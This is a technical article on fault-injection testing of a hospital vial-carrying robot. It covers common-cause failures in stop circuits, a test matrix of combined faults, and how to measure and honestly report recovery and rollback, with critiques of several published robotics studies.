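In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), researchers gave a robot the wrong position for a bolt, as a faulty vision system might. The operator noticed the error only while the tool was moving into place, then took control and finished the job remotely. The test covered one scenario, but it included the fault, the operator's detection of it and the takeover in a single sequence. The vial robot's maker could run a similar test by shifting the robot's map 20 cm during a surprise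 trial.

### Faults that disable both channels

Two channels of a stop circuit that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent. Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. With *p* as the failure rate of one channel and *β* as the shared fraction, the joint rate is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and the second adds 0.9 in a million. The two channels therefore fail together about 51 times per million demands, roughly 50 times the rate calculated by assuming that they fail independently.

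If each channel becomes ten times as reliable, the joint failure rate falls only tenfold, to about 5 in a million, rather than the hundredfold expected if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel exposed to the same shared cause would hardly change the rate, but halving the fraction of failures that are shared would halve it.

Nobody knows *β* exactly for a new design. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a conservative value of 10%, which in this example means the channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands. ISO 13849-1 instead uses a checklist, and a design with redundant channels needs at least 65 points for measures such as separating the cables. The checklist is useful at the design stage, but a high score doesn't show that the installer kept the cables apart.

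Counting failures isn't practical either, because showing with 95% confidence that both channels fail together in fewer than 5 of 100,000 presses would take about 60,000 presses without a joint failure. It is quicker to find the parts both channels share and make them fail. In VALU3S's *UC2*, for example, the vehicle can stay connected if one of its two mobile networks goes down, but it relies on one small onboard computer to distribute the operator's commands and one central server to connect it to the operator. The vehicle would pass a test that switches off one network. Crashing the small computer would make both networks useless and show whether the vehicle then stops.

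The vial robot's red button and the supervisor's stop both act through the same drives, even though the button is wired and the supervisor's stop uses radio. A drive that does not respond to its input therefore defeats both. The tester should inject that fault while using each stop in turn, and check that removing the torque and closing the brakes still halts the robot.

### A test matrix for the vial robot

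The seven faults in the list form 21 pairs. Testing every pair in all five phases of the task with both stops would take 210 set-ups. At 300 runs each and two minutes a run, that is 2,100 hours, so the engineer has to choose which pairs to test. The most useful are those in which one fault hides the other or disables the protection against it.

Badly worn brakes would pass every ordinary stop test, because the drives normally slow the robot and the spring brakes close only after it has stopped. If the battery also cuts out, the drives can't brake, and the spring brakes have to stop the robot while it is moving. Suppose the brakes take 0.05 s to close and then slow the robot at 4 m/s² when new. From 1.5 m/s, the robot stops in 0.36 m, within the 0.40 m allowed for a stop with the red button. At half the braking force, it needs 0.64 m. The brakes must keep about 87% of their original force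 to stop the robot within 0.40 m, so maintenance staff can use that figure as the replacement limit.

Two faults can also cancel out in the measurements. If messages arrive 0.4 s late, the robot should detect from their time stamps that they are old. But if its own clock is also 0.4 s behind, late messages look new, so the robot keeps driving and responds late to a stop command, even though either fault alone would have stopped it. The robot can avoid this by sending the console a random number and timing the reply on its own clock, since a constant clock error doesn't affect the measured interval.

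All limits in this matrix are illustrative. The vials are plastic and contain water, and the robot starts at 1.5 m/s with a full tray.

| Faults together | Override | Where to test | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main computer overloaded; network loses one message in five | Supervisor's stop | Bench, then live | The drives respond within 0.5 s and nothing spills |
| Messages 0.4 s late; robot's clock 0.4 s slow | Supervisor's stop | Bench | It detects the delay and brakes before the supervisor presses |
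| Battery cuts out; brakes worn to the replacement limit | Red button | Live | It stops within 0.40 m |
| Scanner misses a dummy; supervisor's picture freezes | None, because the aisle looks clear | Simulation, then live | It brakes once the picture is 0.5 s old |
| Crushed cable joins the wires of both button channels | Red button | Bench | The relay detects the fault and stops the robot before anyone presses |
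| Battery dips; main computer restarts 1 s after the press | Red button | Live | It stays still through the restart until someone resets it |

The first row allows 0.5 s because the network may lose every "stop" message. The last "run" message can take 0.07 s to arrive, the watchdog waits 0.3 s, and the controller and drives need 0.08 s, for a total of 0.45 s. With a response time of 0.5 s and gentle braking, the robot travels 1.31 m after the press. The engineer has to use that distance when setting the speed, or make the robot slow down as soon as it starts losing messages.

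The tester should inject each fault alone before combining it with another, so that a failure in the combined test can be attributed to the combination. Automated bench tests can run 300 times overnight. The maker may be able to afford only 30 live runs, in which case the report should give the weaker upper bound on the failure rate that 30 runs support. After the last live run, the tester should remove every injected fault and repeat the ordinary stop test, because a hard stop on worn brakes or a sudden power cut may have damaged the robot.

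## Measuring whether recovery and rollback succeed

A stop test ends when the robot stands still, but the vials, the records and the aisle may still be in disorder. The robot or a person then has to put them back in order, and this recovery needs its own test. As in the earlier tests, testers inject a fault and record what happens.

### What to count

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
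| Faults detected | Faults that the robot detected within a set time | All faults that took effect |
| Unsafe continuation | Runs in which the robot carried on despite a dangerous fault | All faults that took effect |
| Recovery success | Runs that reached a state from which the task could go on or end safely, with no safety limit broken on the way | All faults that took effect |
| Rollback success | Runs that returned to the chosen earlier state, within stated tolerances | All runs that called for a rollback |
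| Time to recover | Time from the start of the fault until someone has verified the sound state | Recovered runs, with the number of unrecovered runs beside it |
| Damage left behind | Broken vials, spills, lost samples and wrong records | All runs |
| Human help | Calls for help, and the minutes each one took | All runs |

Testers need all seven figures because a robot can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, a robot that stops and calls a technician at every fault it detects will rarely continue unsafely, but it will never recover without help.

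### Judging success from the physical state

A robot's own report that recovery or rollback succeeded isn't good evidence, because the fault may have corrupted the report. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes a robot arm whose controlling program accepts a grasp only if a sensor in the gripper confirms it. If the grasping software reports success but the gripper is empty, the program records a failure. The program also checks a camera image, because the gripper sensor can't identify the object.

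A tester also needs evidence from outside the robot. In *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a person judged each run from video. The robot had to reach the goal within five minutes, and the result had to last at least 3 s. In the task of pushing a brush into a tube, knocking the tube over counted as a failure even if the robot could have tried again.

For the vial robot, the tester would weigh each vial, read its label, inspect the floor and compare the sample records with the tray. Three seconds would be too short a wait to detect a cracked vial, which may take minutes to leak a visible amount.

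The recovery itself must also be safe. If the arm returns vial 7 to its place but swings through the space where a technician is kneeling, the recovery has failed. The tester therefore has to record speed, force and distance from people throughout, and report how many recoveries were both successful and safe, because separate rates don't show this. In one of the methods that Qin and colleagues tested, 58.0% of recoveries succeeded and 53.8% followed the rules. If both figures refer to the same runs, the share that did both could be from 12% to 54%.

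A report should also count separately the runs that completed the task and the runs that ended safely without completing it. Liu and colleagues count a safe stop as a failure in their tests of AquaMend because the task remains unfinished, which is reasonable for measuring how much work a robot completes. After an override, however, a robot that holds its tray level and waits for staff may have done what its exit plan requires.

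### Recovery scored apart from detection

Qin and colleagues measured detection, recovery and rollback in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. They compared their control layer with five alternatives, using five random seeds of 200 trials each. One alternative executed every action directly. Three checked actions only before the actions started, and two of these imitated the published systems AutoRT and RoboGuard. The fifth put safety checks inside each skill.

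| Method | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Recovery success | Rollback success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 0% | 100% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 0% | 100% | 32.0% | 0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 0% | 100% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% | 41.1% |
| Separate control layer | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% | 53.3% |

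The control layer leads in every column, but several of these figures follow from how the researchers built the simulation. The methods that only check actions beforehand have no monitor, so they could not detect violations once an action had begun. The program decided at random whether the control layer's monitor detected each violation, with the probability set to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% in each of four environments. These settings average 60%, so the measured detection rate of 61.3% largely reproduces them.

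The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming too close. The monitor looked for people only in the environment meant to be shared with them, which made up about a quarter of the trials, so the low rate doesn't mean it missed three out of four people in that environment. But if someone selected the wrong environment on a real robot, the monitor would ignore every person who approached.

The 22.2% rate for unsafe continuation may be too low. The monitor missed 38.7% of violations, so about 16% of all violations were neither detected nor counted as unsafe continuation. A second test, in which Qin and colleagues varied the monitor's sensitivity, suggests why. The detection and unsafe continuation rates add up to 79.6% at every reported setting up to 0.6, but to 96.4% at 0.8 and 1.0. The monitor looks for people only at settings above 0.7, and approaches by people were one of six violation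 types, or 16.7%, which is close to the 16.8-point increase. It appears that when the monitor was set to ignore people, the program didn't count continuing near them as unsafe. A stricter count would put unsafe continuation at up to 38.7%.

The recovery figure has a different problem, which is that it barely depends on the monitor. When Qin and colleagues removed the monitor, recovery fell only from 93.0% to 89.9%. The 93.0% is this test's own baseline, slightly above the 90.7% in the main results. With the monitor present but its sensitivity set to zero, recovery was still 90.5%. They take this as evidence that recovery works independently of how the monitor is tuned. But a real robot can't start a recovery until something detects the failure, so the simulation must have started recoveries without waiting for the monitor.

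If a robot detected 61.3% of its failures and recovered from 90.7% of those but none of the others, it would recover from about 56% of all failures (0.613 × 0.907). If the undetected failures were instead resolved as often as under direct execution, the total would be about 69%. These figures are only illustrations, because Qin and colleagues tested detection and recovery with different kinds of failure, but they show how far a 90.7% recovery rate could overstate what a user would see.

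The test of human override also involved no people. The program decided each approval at random and checked whether the layer blocked high-risk actions that lacked approval. The layer blocked all of them, but blocked none when the override interface was removed. This is a useful test of the approval gate, but it doesn't measure how quickly people respond or show what happens when someone interrupts an action that has already started.

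The results differed little among the five seeds, so the control layer's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. More trials would make the averages more precise but wouldn't make the built-in probabilities more realistic. The experiment is best read as a check that the parts of the design work together, and its percentages can't be used to predict how often a physical robot would recover.

### Recovery on physical robots

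Ge and colleagues tested recovery on real robot arms. To teach a robot to recover, people usually set up a mistake, steer the robot through the correction and reset everything. This produced about 49 examples an hour, compared with about 517 when people wearing cameras corrected the same kinds of mistake with their own hands. Because a human hand moves differently from a gripper, the method uses the human examples to teach the robot when to correct and by how much, and examples recorded on the robot to teach it the movements.

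The four tasks were inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, fitting a disk into a groove and stacking two cubes. Each version of the policy had 20 attempts per task from a normal start and 20 from a staged failure, for a total of 80 attempts from each kind of start. All versions had learned from recordings of the robot succeeding, 50 for each task.

| Additional examples per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a staged failure |
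|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same examples, with the new method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The policy in the first row could do the tasks more than a third of the time, yet it never recovered after a failure. An engineer therefore can't infer how well a robot recovers from how well it works normally.

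Human examples also helped when robot examples were scarce. With only 20 robot recoveries per task, raising the number of human recoveries from 100 to 600 increased success after a failure from 52.5% to 75.0% (from 42 to 60 of 80 attempts). The policy reached 85.0% with 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones, so human examples can't fully replace robot examples.

With only 80 attempts, the success rates are considerably uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 91% for the best result, 68 of 80, and about 65% to 83% for 60 of 80. These intervals apply only to the four tasks and the kinds of failure tested.

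The staged failures were of the same kinds as those in the training examples. Each trial began after the mistake, with the brush still in the robot's gripper or the cube within reach. The robot had to recognise the failure from its own observations, which makes the test harder than one in which the robot is told about the fault. But starting partway through can make the task easier, which may be why the best policy did better after a failure than from a normal start.

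Learning to recover can also make a robot worse at its ordinary work. The method includes a switch that activates the correction only when the robot appears to need it. When the correction was always active, success from a normal start fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. A recovery test should therefore always include some runs without a fault.

### A failure that the reviewer missed

*FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery only in simulation. A learned policy moved two robot arms, and the model GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements and guided corrections. To save time, the system reviewed movements less often as it gained experience with a task. The robot completed 63 of 65 runs across four tasks.

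For one of these tasks, sorting objects into baskets, Lin and colleagues followed recovery in detail over eight runs. The system started 16 recoveries and returned to its normal review schedule after each one. They point out that this measures whether an intervention ended, not whether the task succeeded. Even if the recoveries had been independent, 16 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. They weren't independent, because the runs shared a memory.

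A failed run in another task, folding clothes, is more informative. The model reviewed the run 20 times but never started a recovery, and the run ended with a score of 0.2. A count of recoveries would leave this run out. A maker who reported only the share of recoveries that succeeded could therefore claim 100% for a robot that had missed most of its failures.

### Measuring a return to an earlier state

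Recovery tests often don't measure rollback. Ge and colleagues ended a run as a failure if the robot went back to its starting pose or began the task again, so that it couldn't erase a mistake by restarting. This was sensible for their purpose, but a robot that correctly returned a vial to the tray and started again could fail such a test. To measure rollback, the tester has to choose the target state beforehand and set tolerances for it. For example, the vial might have to be upright in the right slot, within 5 mm of the target position, with its label readable.

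The 53.3% rollback rate in Qin and colleagues' simulation depends on both how often a rollback was available and how often it worked. Some skills had no rollback, and for the others, each rollback attempt had a set 88–92% probability of success. At about 90% per attempt, a rate of 53.3% means that a rollback was available in roughly 59% of cases. A report should give availability and reliability separately, because a maker would improve the first by designing rollbacks for more skills and the second by improving existing rollbacks.

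In physics simulations, Liu and colleagues gave robots pouring tasks in which someone swapped the cups, added water or disturbed a sensor. A method that only undid actions, without measuring again, succeeded in 20 of 80 runs. AquaMend succeeded in all 80, but so did an older troubleshooting method and a complete restart, so the test was too easy to distinguish those three.

A later test with 32 scenarios did separate them somewhat.

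| Method | Recovered | Average time spent on rollback | Average penalty for errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AquaMend | 28 of 32 | 2.8 s | 14.4 s |
| Older troubleshooting method | 25 of 32 | 14.4 s | 9.7 s |
| Complete restart | 24 of 32 | 24.5 s | 14.4 s |

The penalty converts each remaining error into seconds of simulated time. AquaMend spent less time undoing work than the troubleshooting method but left more errors behind, so their average total losses were almost equal, at 71.4 and 72.1. A combined score alone would not show this tradeoff. A hospital that cares mainly about wrong sample records might prefer the troubleshooting method, although it recovered in fewer scenarios.

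Returning to an earlier state can also mean checking that earlier progress still holds. In one run, Lin and colleagues' robot was about to drop a toy rabbit outside a basket. The system selected a saved state in which two other rabbits were in the basket and confirmed that they were still there. It then had to correct the original mistake separately. The vial robot should also treat these as separate steps, because verifying that eight vials are still on the tray doesn't resolve what happened to the ninth.

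Galanti and colleagues come closest to a physical rollback. In one of their tasks, a real robot arm memorises the objects on a table, someone rearranges them out of its view, and the arm puts them back. The paper shows a single uncut run of this task. Its main result, a success rate above 90% on tasks that need reasoning, also covers abilities such as following conditions and using general knowledge, so it isn't a rollback success rate.

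### How long a recovery takes

As in the test for farm robots, a time measured from detection would be misleading, so the clock should start when the fault begins.

Simulated times can also be misleading. Recovery took an average of 0.169 s in Qin and colleagues' simulation. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 8 cm in that time, too little to put most objects back. The 0.169 s may be a better measure of how long the software takes to choose a recovery than of how long the robot takes to carry it out.

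In Lin and colleagues' simulation, recovering a bottle that slipped from the gripper took 50 control steps of 0.04 s each, or 2 s of simulated time, but the computers needed 480 s to run them. Across all 20 runs of that task, interaction with the reviewing model took up 89.7% of the total running time. On a real bench, a dropped vial would keep moving while the model worked and could roll to the floor before the first review was complete. The relevant recovery time for a physical robot is therefore much closer to 480 s than to 2 s, unless the reviews become far faster or a simpler controller secures the vial first.

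### How faults, retries and exclusions change a score

A recovery score can depend more on which faults are tested than on improvements to the robot. AquaMend succeeded in 99.9% of runs on pouring tasks without irreversible steps. Adding tasks with irreversible steps, where it succeeded half the time, lowered the overall rate to 90.1%. On a separate stress test it averaged 97.6%, but that average excluded three groups of difficult cases, which the researchers reported separately. Its success rates in those groups were 78.0%, 42.5% and, where several cups were almost equally full, 2.5%. If such near-ties made up a tenth of all cases and the rest resembled those in the stress-test average, the overall rate would be about 88%.

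False alarms, by contrast, can raise the measured success rate. Eight of the 32 scenarios in the later test contained no real fault, and AquaMend handled all eight correctly. Without them, its success rate would be 20 of 24, or 83%, instead of 28 of 32, or 88%. The rate for a version that took no extra measurements would fall from 66% to 54%. Tests should include false alarms to check whether a robot undoes sound work, but those results should be reported separately.

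The retry limit also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to pick up a fallen vial succeeds 60% of the time, breaks the vial 5% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.

| Attempts allowed | Vial recovered | Vial broken | Robot calls for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| 2 | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 7% | 4% |

The robot is equally skilled in all three rows, so two robots can be compared only if they have the same limits on attempts and time. These limits differ widely in published tests. Ge and colleagues allowed repeated attempts for five minutes, Galanti and colleagues' robot retries an unconfirmed grasp once before switching to a different method of control, and Lin and colleagues' system makes two local attempts before it turns to a saved state, if one is available. The table's figures apply only if attempts are independent, which they aren't when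 a lasting fault, such as a loose finger pad, causes the failures.

Excluding runs can easily raise a score by accident. Lin and colleagues left out runs that a network or computer fault interrupted. That is fair for measuring how well a robot folds clothes. But network faults are one of the main things to test in a robot that depends on a remote supervisor, so the same exclusion would remove the failures that matter most. Liu and colleagues kept failed and partial runs in all their totals, which is the better default. Their results also show why failed and partial runs matter when comparing time spent. The version without extra measurements spent less time on sensing, undoing and continuing than AquaMend did, partly because it finished fewer tasks.

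### A reporting template

This example for the vial robot shows what a complete report would contain. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Machine | Hardware, software and model versions; full tray; top speed 1.5 m/s |
| Faults | 300 runs, 30 for each of ten faults, each confirmed as active; 30 further runs with false alarms |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Limits | Two attempts and five minutes |
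| Who judged success | A person who didn't know the software version, using outside cameras, weights and labels |
| Faults detected | 264 of 300 |
| Unsafe continuation | 21 of 300 |
| Recovered without help | 198 of 300: 171 completed the delivery and 27 ended it safely |
| Reached a sound state but broke a safety limit on the way | 8 of 300, counted as failures |
| Recovered with human help | 50 of 300 |
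| Rollback | 100 runs called for one; 80 had one available; 72 succeeded |
| Time to recover | Median 24 s, 95th percentile 270 s, longest 296 s; 52 runs did not recover |
| Damage left behind | 5 broken vials, 11 spills, 3 wrong records |
| Human help | 58 calls, with a median of 3 minutes each |
| False alarms | The robot undid sound work in 2 of 30 |
| Deliveries without a fault | 97 of 100 succeeded, against 98 of 100 before the recovery software was added |

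The robot tried to recover by itself in 220 of the 264 runs in which it detected the fault, and called for help immediately in the other 44. Its maker could truthfully advertise a recovery rate of 90% (198 of 220 attempts), 75% (198 of 264 detected faults) or 66% (198 of 300 faults). A hospital needs the last figure, because its staff will have to deal with the third of faults that the robot doesn't recover from.

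The report should also break down each result by fault. If the robot recovered from none of the 30 power failures but did well on the other nine faults, an average of 66% would not show that power failure is the fault the maker most needs to fix.
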